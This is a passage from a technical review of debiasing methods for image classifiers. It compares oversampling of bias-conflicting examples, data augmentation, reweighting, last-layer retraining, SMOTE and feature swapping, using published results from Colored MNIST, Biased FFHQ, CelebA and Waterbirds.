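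### Side effects of switching augmentation on

MoDAD's ablations show how much the choice of images matters, but not how much augmentation adds, because every version keeps the augmentation. Pastore and colleagues replaced their detector with the selection step of Just Train Twice (JTT), which treats the errors of a briefly trained model as exceptions. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces fell from 68.33% to 61.13%. In another test, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% exceptions, accuracy was 37.88% with a default detection threshold and 50.48% with thresholds fitted to each class.

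This matters for the PGD ablation, because PGD augments images in both stages. Switching augmentation off presumably affects the biased model too, and any exceptions that model then memorises will be sampled less often in the second stage. Some of the gain in the PGD table may therefore come from finding the exceptions more reliably rather than from showing them in more varied forms. An experimenter could separate the two effects by computing the sampling probabilities once and using them to train the final model with and without augmentation.

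Augmentation also regularises a network when there is no shortcut. Hernández-García and König (2019), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, compared it with weight decay (the L2 penalty) and dropout across several networks and amounts of training data. Augmentation alone adapted easily to these changes, whereas weight decay and dropout had to be retuned each time.

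That finding means that switching augmentation off without retuning the penalty may make plain oversampling look worse than it needs to, because the best penalty for augmented images may be too weak for exact copies. Byrd and Lipton's experiments support this concern, since an L2 penalty preserved some of the effect of upweighting. None of the three papers mentions retuning its penalties for the runs without augmentation.

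Comparisons can also mislead when a new method uses augmentation and the methods it is compared with do not. Ahn and colleagues avoided this by using the same transformations for every method on a given dataset, and Han and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from that paper. Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Pastore and colleagues report 60.13% for ordinary training on the bias-conflicting faces, about 4 points above the figure in Han and colleagues' paper. A difference of that size can easily be mistaken for the effect of a method.

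### The missing run

The control that would settle most of this crosses the two factors. It needs ordinary training without augmentation ($A_{\text{O}}$), ordinary training with it ($A_{\text{OA}}$), resampling without it ($A_{\text{R}}$) and resampling with it ($A_{\text{RA}}$). The extra benefit that augmentation brings to resampling in particular is

$$I=(A_{\text{RA}}-A_{\text{R}})-(A_{\text{OA}}-A_{\text{O}})$$

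If $I$ is zero, augmentation helps resampling exactly as much as it helps ordinary training. All three papers report all of these scores except $A_{\text{O}}$. The reported scores are still enough to calculate how low $A_{\text{O}}$ would have to be for $I$ to reach zero. This break-even value is $A_{\text{OA}}$ minus the gain from augmentation under resampling.

| Experiment | Ordinary training, augmented | Gain under resampling | Break-even for ordinary training without augmentation |
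|---|---|---|---|
| Partly grey CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 88.5 | 9.9 | 78.6 |
| Colored MNIST, 0.5%, Ahn and colleagues | 60.94 | 3.70 | 57.24 |
| Colored MNIST, 0.5%, Han and colleagues | 60.94 | 1.58 | 59.36 |
| Multi-bias MNIST, 10%, Ahn and colleagues | 25.23 | 15.68 | 9.55 |
| Biased FFHQ, bias-conflicting, Han and colleagues | 55.93 | 13.40 | 42.53 |

*If ordinary training without augmentation scores above the last column, augmentation helps resampling more than it helps ordinary training. The rows for digits and faces use GCE.*

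Wang and colleagues don't report a score on the partly grey photographs for training with neither oversampling nor augmentation. If that score was 78.6%, augmentation added 9.9 points both with and without oversampling. If it was above 79.2%, exact copies did worse than no oversampling. Without it, their result shows that plain oversampling did badly without augmentation, but not that the copies were to blame.

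The case is weakest for Colored MNIST. Augmentation would need to add only about 4 points to ordinary training to match what it added to PGD, and colour jitter weakens the colour cue under ordinary training too. Lee and colleagues report 35.19% for ordinary training without augmentation, far below the break-even values, but they used a different kind of network.

Multi-bias MNIST gives better evidence. A model that guesses, or relies on any one of the bias attributes, would score about 10% on its test set, which is above the break-even value of 9.55%. Augmentation must therefore have added more to resampling than to ordinary training, unless ordinary training without augmentation did worse than guessing. If it scored only about 10%, the margin is small given the noise in the scores. Without GCE, the break-even value rises to 19.11% and the argument no longer works.

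For faces, the ordinary-training score from Pastore and colleagues can stand in for the missing run. They used the same kind of pretrained network and list no random steps in preparing these images. Their score of 60.13% is far above the break-even value of 42.53%. The optimiser and some other settings differ, but those differences would have to account for more than 17 points to reverse the conclusion. Biased FFHQ is therefore the best evidence that augmentation gives oversampled exceptions a benefit it doesn't give ordinary training.

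A new experiment could do better with little extra work by using a dataset with known bias labels and setting the sampling probabilities from those labels, so that augmentation couldn't change which images training repeats. All four runs would have the same number of updates and separately tuned penalties. If the augmentation used only transformations that leave the cue unchanged, such as rotating coloured digits, the results would show whether altering the copies helps for reasons other than weakening the cue.

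### Too few exceptions, or none

Augmented oversampling can still overfit when the exceptions are few and differ strongly from the other images. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with four other bias attributes in place of grey.

| What sets the rarer images apart | Ordinary training | Oversampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped to the central 28×28 pixels | 89.2 | 90.1 | +0.9 |
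| Half the resolution | 85.6 | 85.4 | −0.2 |
| A quarter of the resolution | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
| Taken from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 | 79.4 | 78.6 | −0.8 |

*Accuracy (%) from Wang and colleagues. In half of the classes the altered images are rare, and in the other half they are the majority.*

These runs follow the first experiment's protocol, apparently including its crops and flips. The researchers traced the drop in accuracy on pictures from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, to the five classes where such pictures were rare. The network had overfitted the few ImageNet pictures it saw repeatedly. A gentler reweighting brought accuracy back only to 79.2%, about level with ordinary training.

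Knowing exactly which examples are exceptions doesn't remove the limit either. Pastore and colleagues ran MoDAD on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the true bias labels in place of their detector. MoDAD keeps exceptions at about 80% of each batch, whatever their share of the dataset, so changing that share mainly changes the number of different exceptions.

| Different bias-conflicting images | With the detector | With the true labels |
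|---|---|---|
| 228 (0.5%) | 27.26 | 35.98 |
| 887 (2%) | 41.27 | 45.47 |
| 2,242 (5%) | 50.48 | 53.84 |

*Average accuracy (%) of MoDAD on Corrupted CIFAR-10, from Pastore and colleagues. The image counts come from the dataset's published versions.*

With true labels, accuracy rose by 18 points as the pool grew tenfold, even though training also used random crops and flips. This extends Lee and colleagues' 2021 result to a method that adds altered copies. The starting model also improves as exceptions become more common, so not all of the 18 points come from the more varied copies in the final stage. Still, three altered copies of each of 228 images did not replace 2,000 new images.

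Biased action recognition (BAR) is the extreme case because, according to Han and colleagues, its training set has no counterexamples to augment. Pastore and colleagues say only that a "great majority" of the training images of climbing show rock climbing. The disagreement is hard to settle because BAR has no labels for the bias attribute.

When every method used augmentation, ordinary training scored 63.15% on BAR, PGD 65.39% and Han and colleagues' method 66.11%. The test set has 654 images, so PGD's lead over ordinary training is about 15 images. Han and colleagues' method varied by more than 3 points between runs, about as much as its lead over ordinary training.

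MoDAD did much better on BAR, with 69.83% against 58.00% for ordinary training. The gain may come from useful variation among the training images, or from a few real counterexamples. Baseline scores also differ by several points between papers. JTT scores 68.53% in Pastore and colleagues' comparison and 63.62% in the one by Ahn and colleagues, who tuned it without bias labels. The gain is therefore weak evidence that augmentation can make up for absent counterexamples.

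Resampling can also slightly lower accuracy when a dataset has no shortcut to correct. On ordinary CIFAR-10, MoDAD lowered accuracy from 84.98% to 82.87%. PGD lowered accuracy from 99.04% to 98.43% on a version of Colored MNIST where colour did not predict the digit, but raised it from 94.24% to 94.79% on CIFAR-10.

### A second shortcut

Real datasets often contain several cues, and an augmentation may disturb only some of them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), in which Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

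A small linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two cues and a weak core feature all point to the right label in training, with values 1, 1 and 0.2. To reach a margin of 1, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1+w_2+0.2\,w_3\ge 1$$

The shortest solution is about $(0.49,\,0.49,\,0.10)$, so the model relies equally on the two cues. If the first cue is right on a new image and the second is wrong, they cancel and only the core feature affects the score. The score is then about $+0.02$, just enough to classify the image correctly.

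Suppose augmentation scrambles the first cue, setting it to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The condition must hold for both values, and the shortest solution becomes about $(0,\,0.96,\,0.19)$. The weight on the core feature doubles, but so does the weight on the second cue, which is a much stronger feature. The same new image was classified correctly before the augmentation, but it now scores about $-0.92$, which is clearly wrong.

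Oversampling can also weaken one shortcut while reinforcing others. In Multi-bias MNIST at the 10% setting, an image with an unusual digit colour still has a 90% chance of carrying the letter that usually goes with its digit, and the same is true of each of the other five bias attributes. Drawing such images more often therefore weakens the digit-colour shortcut but gives the network many more examples that support the other six. Colour jitter would disturb the four colour attributes, but the letter, the garment and the Japanese character would keep their shapes and still predict the digit.

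The scores on this dataset fit that concern. Every method used the same augmentation, yet at the 10% setting Lee and colleagues' feature-swapping method scored 25.75% and JTT 25.34%, about the same as ordinary training at 25.23%. The method of Nam and colleagues scored only 19.18%, while PGD reached 61.38% and Han and colleagues' method 62.21%. These averages don't show which cues each network used. To detect the effect that Li and colleagues describe, researchers would need to change one bias attribute at a time in the test images and compare networks trained with and without augmentation.

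*Peel, Don't Whack* treats partial coverage as normal, because any set of edits will address only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also points out that data alone can't always reveal which features are shortcuts, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Choosing augmentations therefore requires outside knowledge of the task.

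### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found random crops and colour jitter can do this on ImageNet, and it examines whether augmentations that blend two training images have the same problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues, in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), found that augmentation can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by up to 20%. They attribute the losses largely to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car, for example, may show little more than a wheel, and "car wheel" is a separate ImageNet class. Adapting the augmentation to the class recovered some of the loss, raising accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

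*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the problem by the gap between the best and worst classes. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the increase in unevenness is

$$\Delta=\big(\max_c A_c-\min_c A_c\big)_{\text{augmented}}-\big(\max_c A_c-\min_c A_c\big)_{\text{not augmented}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that augmentation has widened the gap. The gap can widen because the best class improves, even if no class gets worse. Reporting the accuracy of each class shows whether any did.

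These studies concern ordinary image classification, not oversampled exceptions, but the same problem could go unseen in the resampling ablations because they report averages over all classes. Han and colleagues' 1.58-point gain on Colored MNIST could come from one digit losing 5 points and the other nine gaining 2.3 each. Digits such as 6 and 9, which strong rotation can confuse, would be the first to check. On Biased FFHQ, a 13.40-point average gain on the exceptions could combine a large improvement for older women with a small improvement, or a loss, for younger men.

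## When does repeating examples without augmentation work?

Plain oversampling sometimes works well. Two of the largest gains were on the CelebA hair-colour task and CivilComments, where Ahn and colleagues did not use the augmentation they applied to their other datasets.

### Faces and comments without augmentation

PGD reached much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on both CelebA and CivilComments. Han and colleagues reported nearly the same results for their own resampling method, 88.9% on CelebA and 70.9% on CivilComments.

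| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9 | 47.7 | 92.1 | 58.6 |
| JTT | 88.1 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| CNC | 88.9 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 68.9 |
| PGD | 88.6 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 70.6 |

*Test accuracy (%) from Ahn and colleagues, who took every row except their own from an earlier paper.*

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, also relies on repetition: when training a second model, it gives a fixed amount of extra weight to the examples the first model got wrong. Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) has a more elaborate second stage, which trains the network to represent examples of the same class similarly, even where the first model gave them different labels. PGD matched CNC on the worst CelebA group by resampling alone.

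Ahn and colleagues describe no preparation of the CelebA photographs beyond setting their size to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network apparently saw exact copies. They did not test augmentation on either dataset, so altered copies might have done better still. The gain on CelebA came with a 6-point drop in average accuracy, while average accuracy on CivilComments did not change.

Several conditions may have helped repetition work without augmentation. CelebA contains roughly 1,400 blond men, compared with 96 bias-conflicting faces in Biased FFHQ. Weight decay was 0.01 on both datasets, ten times the setting for Colored MNIST. On CivilComments, training started from a pretrained language model and lasted only five epochs.

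PGD did much worse on CelebA when other researchers changed most of these conditions. In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built smaller training sets from CelebA with 200, 400 or 1,000 bias-conflicting images. They added random flips and apparently used a weight decay of 0.0001. PGD scored 78.07%, 79.26% and 83.47%, while ordinary training scored 77.43%, 80.58% and 86.35%, so PGD did worse on two of the three sets even though its copies were slightly augmented. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

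### A few hundred digits, copied exactly

Do and colleagues also tested resampling with known bias labels, which removes any errors in finding the exceptions. If $a_n$ is the bias attribute of example $n$ and $y_n$ its label, they draw the example in proportion to

$$w_n=\frac{1}{p(y_n\mid a_n)}$$

where $p(y_n\mid a_n)$ is the share of training examples with that bias attribute that have that label. They call this weighted sampling. Using $w_n$ to multiply the loss instead is loss weighting.

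On Colored MNIST with 0.5% exceptions, 99.5% of the images with a given colour show the usual digit, and each of the other nine digits appears in about 0.056%. An exception therefore has a weight of about 1,800, and a bias-aligned image has a weight of about 1. Exceptions make up 90% of the draws, as they would in an unbiased dataset. In the running example of 60,000 images and 300 exceptions, training would draw each exception 180 times per epoch, or 21,600 times over the 120 epochs that Do and colleagues used.

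| Dataset and augmentation | Share of exceptions | Ordinary training | Weighted sampling | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, none | 0.5% | 80.18 | 96.15 | 96.16 |
| | 1% | 87.48 | 97.58 | 97.11 |
| | 5% | 97.04 | 98.92 | 98.55 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, crops and flips | 0.5% | 28.00 | 31.02 | 36.50 |
| | 1% | 34.56 | 40.06 | 46.41 |
| | 5% | 59.33 | 69.91 | 70.29 |
| Biased CelebA, flips | 0.5% | 77.43 | 78.48 | 86.49 |
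| | 1% | 80.58 | 82.41 | 85.32 |
| | 5% | 86.35 | 86.90 | 87.83 |

*Test accuracy (%) with known bias labels, from Do and colleagues. Biased CelebA is their smaller version of the hair-colour task.*

Exact copies worked best on the digits, where they raised accuracy by 16 points at the lowest share of counterexamples, with no augmentation, pretraining or weight decay listed. PGD, which has to find the counterexamples itself, also scored 96.15% on these digits without augmentation, close to the 96.88% that Ahn and colleagues reported with augmentation on their own version.

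These results make it hard to generalise from the 2021 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which oversampling 491 exceptions gave only 67.19% accuracy. Do and colleagues reached 97.58% with the same 1% share of exceptions. Their experiment used digits with coloured backgrounds and filled more of each batch with exceptions, but the difference in networks may matter more. Lee and colleagues used a fully connected network, and Do and colleagues adapted PGD's small convolutional one. Ordinary training already reached 87.48% with the convolutional network, compared with 52.09% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which left much less of the shortcut to correct.

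On photographs, sampling helped far less, even with crops or flips. On Biased CelebA with 200 exceptions, sampling added about 1 point. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy rose quickly and then declined as training continued. Do and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling left the data too uniform. The decline is consistent with memorisation, though they don't measure memorisation directly.

### Resampling or reweighting?

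Loss weighting did better than sampling on both photograph datasets, but PGD did slightly better with resampling. On Colored MNIST, PGD's advantage from resampling shrank from about 2 points when exceptions made up 0.5% of examples to 0.15 points at 1% and 0.11 points at 5%.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, attribute the advantage of resampling to its greater stability. A model with one parameter illustrates the idea. Suppose that an exception has the loss $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $\theta^*$ the best value. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on that example, with weight $w$, gives

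$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta^*=(1-\eta w h)(\theta-\theta^*)$$

If $\eta h=0.1$ and $w=100$, the factor in front is $-9$, so the step overshoots $\theta^*$ and lands nine times as far away on the other side. Resampling replaces this step with 100 steps of weight 1, which have the same total weight but each remove a tenth of the remaining distance. Averaging over a batch reduces the overshoot because the other examples dilute the weight.

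Do and colleagues avoid such steps by rescaling the weights so that the largest is 10. In some runs they also start with equal weights and adjust them gradually, because very small weights on the bias-aligned images slow down learning.

The rescaling complicates their comparison. On Biased CelebA with 200 exceptions, weighted sampling draws each exception about 100 times per epoch. Loss weighting uses each one once, with a weight of at most 10 if the same rescaling applied in these runs. Under stochastic gradient descent, which they used for this dataset, each exception would then get about a tenth as much total weight as with weighted sampling. Loss weighting's higher accuracy after 160 epochs could partly reflect this lower weight. Comparing each method at its best epoch would help to test this.

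On the digits, loss weighting and sampling tied at the 0.5% share, and sampling was slightly ahead at 1% and 5%. These results don't support Do and colleagues' conclusion that loss weighting consistently beats sampling.

A third method, bias balancing, did better than both at the 0.5% share. It scored 97.44% on Colored MNIST, 45.52% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 87.74% on Biased CelebA. Bias balancing corrects for how often each label accompanied the bias attribute in training:

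$$p_{\text{unbiased}}(y\mid x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid a)}$$

If orange nearly always appeared with the label 4, the correction removes the advantage orange gives that label without repeating any images. But the bias attribute must be known.

### Weight decay, early stopping and model selection

According to Do and colleagues, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that group distributionally robust optimisation, which emphasises the group with the highest loss, didn't by itself improve large networks' performance on the worst test group. They proposed combining it with a stronger L2 penalty or early stopping.

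The linear analysis helps to explain why both can matter. There, drawing an example 100 times as often amounts to a margin reduction of $4.6/R$, which fades as the length $R$ of the weight vector grows. An L2 penalty limits $R$. In the simplest case, where every example has margin 1 before scaling by $R$, training minimises

$$e^{-R}+\frac{\lambda}{2}R^2$$

and the best length satisfies $e^{-R}=\lambda R$. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.0001$, $R$ is about 7.2, and the copies count as a margin reduction of 0.64. With $\lambda=0.01$, $R$ is about 3.4 and the reduction is 1.4. Without a penalty, the reduction would shrink towards zero. The weight-decay settings of a deep network don't translate directly into $\lambda$, but a stronger penalty should help copies keep their influence.

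Early stopping also keeps $R$ small. Copies no longer matter at the hard-margin separator, so how early training must stop depends on how fast it approaches that separator. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) measured this for linear classifiers trained on the features of larger networks and found that they had not converged to the separator even after ten times the usual number of steps. In the worst case, the theoretical convergence error falls only as $\log\log t/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Ignoring constants, increasing $t$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers it from 0.24 to 0.21.

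A training run of ordinary length may therefore end while the copies still have an effect. This applies most directly to linear classifiers. In Byrd and Lipton's deep networks, class weights had lost most of their influence after 1,000 epochs.

Accuracy on a validation set with group labels can be used to detect memorisation and decide when to stop training, because it falls when the model stops generalising to new exceptions. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels mattered most for selecting a model and less during training. They also found that subsampling and reweighting classes and groups achieved state-of-the-art accuracy, with faster training and no additional settings to tune compared with more complex methods.

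JTT's results also suggest that model selection matters. JTT was originally tuned using bias labels in the validation set. When Ahn and colleagues tuned it without them, it scored 77.93% on the unbiased test set of Biased FFHQ, barely above the 77.77% of ordinary training. They note that this agrees with the findings of Idrissi and colleagues. The small number of exceptions may also have limited JTT.

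### Collapse when training repeats a whole class

Many datasets have class labels but no group labels, so practitioners often balance the classes instead. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte and colleagues (2024) tested this while fine-tuning pretrained networks (training them further on a new task). With standard settings, either upsampling or upweighting the smaller class led to what they call "catastrophic collapse" in worst-group accuracy. According to Hill and colleagues, this happened on CelebA and CivilComments, the same datasets on which PGD did well.

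Class balancing and PGD repeat different images. On CelebA the smaller class is blond hair, and only 6% of the blond images show men. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that balancing the classes draws each blond image about 3.5 times as often as ordinary training does. Blond men then make up only 3% of the draws, up from less than 1%, while blond women make up 47%, so training repeats many examples of the shortcut along with the exceptions. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the network trains rather than to class balance itself.

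Dropping images from the larger class can also lower worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues found this on some datasets, and Hill and colleagues name Waterbirds as one of them. The standard training set has 3,682 landbirds, 184 of them on water, and 1,113 waterbirds, 56 of them on land. Cutting the landbirds at random to 1,113 leaves about 56 on water. About 95% of the birds in each class still have their usual background, but the number of different exceptions falls from 240 to about 112.

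Subsampling by group also discards some exceptions, but it removes the correlation between bird and background. It helped large networks in the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

### Retraining only the last layer

Collapse doesn't necessarily destroy what a network has learned about the core feature. Hill and colleagues tested last-layer retraining, which trains a whole network in the ordinary way, then replaces the final layer and trains only the new layer on held-out data. The held-out data was 20% of the training set for Waterbirds, and half of the validation set for CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

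On CelebA, a fully trained network with upweighted classes had very low worst-group accuracy. Retraining its last layer with balanced classes brought that accuracy back to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's. The earlier layers must therefore have kept enough information to recognise the exceptions, but the old last layer used that information badly.

Hill and colleagues found little sign that the network's representations of training images had collapsed to a single point per class, even after more than three times the usual training. They had first suspected that retraining helped because the representations of training images had collapsed in this way while those of held-out images had not. The smallest margin within a group also did not predict that group's test accuracy well, with correlations all below 0.3 on Waterbirds.

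A second experiment suggested that the balance of the held-out data mattered instead. The researchers varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave a clear benefit only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of whole networks trained at the same ratio, with average correlations above 0.9. On MultiNLI, a partial exception, accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.

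Exact copies can create this balance. Class-balanced retraining recovered good worst-group accuracy whether the classes were balanced by upsampling, weighting or dropping data. The features stay fixed, so repetition can't make earlier layers encode more details of the repeated images. The held-out images were also new to the network, so it hadn't already memorised them.

Another version of the method, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels in the retraining set. It gives held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to $\beta_{y_i}e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$, where $\hat p_i$ is the first model's probability for the correct label and $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for class size. With $\gamma=5$, an example with $\hat p_i=0.01$ gets about 134 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat p_i=0.99$. These weights resemble the disagreement scores of Han and colleagues, but automatic feature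 reweighting changes only the last layer.

### Fifty-six waterbirds on land

Repeating counterexamples can also work when there are very few of them, if the whole network is pretrained. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on Waterbirds. To find likely counterexamples, he blurred each training image and flagged it if the trained model's prediction changed. He then retrained from the same pretrained starting point, sampling equally often from the flagged and unflagged groups in each class.

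| Group | Training images | Flagged | Ordinary training | Balanced with flags | Balanced with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

*Test accuracy (%) of the three training methods, from Kumar.*

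With true group labels, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appeared about 21 times per epoch, and accuracy on new images of this kind rose by 28.5 points. Oversampling can therefore help even without many different exceptions. But this was a single run, and Kumar does not state the weight decay, the number of epochs or whether training images were randomly altered. Kumar used the blur only to find exceptions, but if the training pipeline also included crops or flips, the method was not plain oversampling.

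Kumar argues that wrongly flagged images do little harm. The results for waterbirds on land support this, since repeating the flagged images gave about four fifths of the gain from using true labels. For landbirds on water, it gave only about a quarter. About two thirds of the flagged landbirds were on land, so training repeated many images that fit the shortcut.

He also interprets the flags as signs of memorisation, because a prediction that depends on private details should be easy to disturb. But heavy blur could also cause flags without memorisation, because it removes the fine details of a bird and leaves the colour of the background. A model that had learned real features of waterbirds might then rely on the background and change its answer for a waterbird on land.

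### Rare classes, clinical groups and SMOTE

Some of the strongest support for copying comes from class imbalance, where one class is rare but no planted cue contradicts its label. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, found that oversampling worked best in almost all the cases they analysed. They recommend repeating examples from the rare classes until the imbalance disappears, and conclude that this does not make convolutional networks overfit, though it can with some older kinds of model.

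That conclusion doesn't directly apply to shortcuts. Copying examples of a class that is merely rare strengthens a signal that few other examples contradict, but a network can keep using a shortcut that fits 99.5% of the images and memorise the rest. Class imbalance is also generally easier to correct, according to Do and colleagues.

In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) studied groups of unequal size in simulated clinical data. Each simulation had 5,000 training patients with five features and a yes-or-no outcome. They compared exact copying, upweighting and two ways of generating artificial patients, using logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. They ran each setting 1,000 times. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't.

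When the features predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, copying and upweighting improved AUC for the underrepresented group. A single model has to compromise between the groups, and extra weight shifts the compromise towards the smaller one. When the same relationship held in both groups, rebalancing only added noise. The effective number of equally weighted patients shows how large this cost can be:

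$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 500 of the 5,000 patients belong to the smaller group, giving both groups equal total weight requires a weight of 5 for each patient in the smaller group and about 0.56 for each of the others. The formula then gives an effective sample size of 1,800, so balancing makes the estimate about as noisy as if the study had lost 3,200 patients. If one rule fits both groups, balancing has no benefit to offset this added noise.

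One of the two generators was the synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE). It creates a new example between a rare example $x_i$ and a similar one $x_j$:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+t\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

SMOTE improved AUC in the same cases as copying did. Its examples are new, but for a linear classifier they may add little. Suppose that $x_i$ and $x_j$ share the label $y$ and both have margins of at least 1. The margin of the new example is

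$$y\,(w\cdot x_{\text{new}})=(1-t)\,y\,(w\cdot x_i)+t\,y\,(w\cdot x_j)\ge1$$

Any weights that fit the two originals therefore also fit every point between them, so SMOTE leaves the hard-margin separator exactly where copies would. The second generator, CTGAN, trains a neural network to produce artificial patients that resemble real ones. These aren't restricted to points between existing patients, but CTGAN improved AUC much less than copying or SMOTE.

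## How can new bias-conflicting examples be made?

The bias-aligned digits in Colored MNIST include many shapes that the few exceptions lack, and rotating or recolouring the exceptions can't produce them. Several methods therefore take the core feature from a bias-aligned image and combine it with a different bias attribute. For example, the shape of a red 0 and the colour of a green 1 can be combined to make a green 0, even if the training set contains none.

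### Swapping features inside the network

Lee and colleagues introduced feature swapping in 2021, in the same paper as their experiment on pool size and sampling rate. Their network has two encoders that each turn an image $x$ into a vector. One vector, $z_i=E_i(x)$, is meant to hold the core feature, and the other, $z_b=E_b(x)$, the bias attribute. Two linear classifiers, $C_i$ and $C_b$, each predict the class from the joined vector $z=[z_i;z_b]$.

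The two halves start out alike, and training pushes them apart. The bias encoder and $C_b$ train with GCE, which keeps them on the shortcut. The core encoder and $C_i$ train with cross-entropy (CE), multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

$$W(z)=\frac{\text{CE}(C_b(z),y)}{\text{CE}(C_i(z),y)+\text{CE}(C_b(z),y)}$$

Suppose that $C_i$ has a loss of 0.5 on two images. If $C_b$ has a loss of 0.01 on the one with the usual colour, its weight is 0.02. If $C_b$ has a loss of 5 on the oddly coloured one, its weight is 0.91. The core encoder therefore learns mainly from images on which the shortcut fails. The full loss for this stage is

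$$L_{\text{dis}}=W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i(z),y)+\lambda_{\text{dis}}\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z),y)$$

Both classifiers receive all of $z$, but the loss of $C_i$ never updates the bias encoder, and the loss of $C_b$ never updates the core encoder.

So far the core encoder still depends on the few real exceptions. The swap addresses this by shuffling the bias vectors within each batch. An image with label $y$ keeps its core vector and receives the bias vector $\tilde z_b$ of a random image with label $\tilde y$, which gives $z_{\text{swap}}=[z_i;\tilde z_b]$. The swapped vectors have their own loss:

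$$L_{\text{swap}}=W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_i(z_{\text{swap}}),y)+\lambda_b\,\text{GCE}(C_b(z_{\text{swap}}),\tilde y)$$

Now $C_i$ must predict the label of the image that supplied the core vector, and $C_b$ the label of the image that supplied the bias vector. Training minimises $L_{\text{dis}}+\lambda_{\text{swap}}L_{\text{swap}}$.

With ten equally common digits, about 230 of the 256 swapped vectors in a batch pair a digit with another digit's colour. The same batch contains about 1.3 real bias-conflicting images when these make up 0.5% of the data. However, the weight $W(z)$ comes from the unswapped image, so a swapped vector built on a bias-aligned digit may start with a weight as low as 0.02. The weight reaches 0.5 only when $C_i$ fits that digit as closely as $C_b$ does. The new combinations may therefore influence training less than their number suggests.

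Swapping starts after 10,000 training steps. Before then, the core vector of a red 0 may still contain information about its colour, so combining it with a green bias vector could produce an input that mixes red and green instead of a green 0.

| Training | Colored MNIST, 1% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | Biased FFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.09 | 25.82 | 56.87 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03 | 27.73 | 59.40 |
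| Swapping from the start | 72.29 | 32.81 | 61.27 |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73 | 52.31 | 63.87 |

*Accuracy (%) in the ablation by Lee and colleagues, on unbiased test sets for the first two datasets and bias-conflicting faces for the third.*

On the digits, the two encoders and the weighting gave 22 of the 30 points gained, before the method made any new examples. Swapping from the start helped on the other two datasets and hurt only on the digits, by less than the spread between runs, although Lee and colleagues write that it makes performance worse. Delaying the swapping then added 9.4 points on the digits and 2.6 on the faces.

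The 52.31% figure for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is doubtful because the paper's main results give 36.49% for the same method at the same share, and 51.13% at the 5% share.

These scores allow a rough comparison between feature swapping and adding real images. On Colored MNIST, swapping with the 1% data closes 88% of the gap between oversampling the 1% pool and oversampling the 5% pool. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it closes 25%, using the 36.49% figure. The experiments differ in network and loss as well as in the new examples, but swapping evidently made up for missing real images much better on coloured digits than on corrupted photographs.

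### Mixing images that contradict the shortcut

A simpler way to combine two images is to blend their pixels. The standard method, mixup, picks random pairs and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

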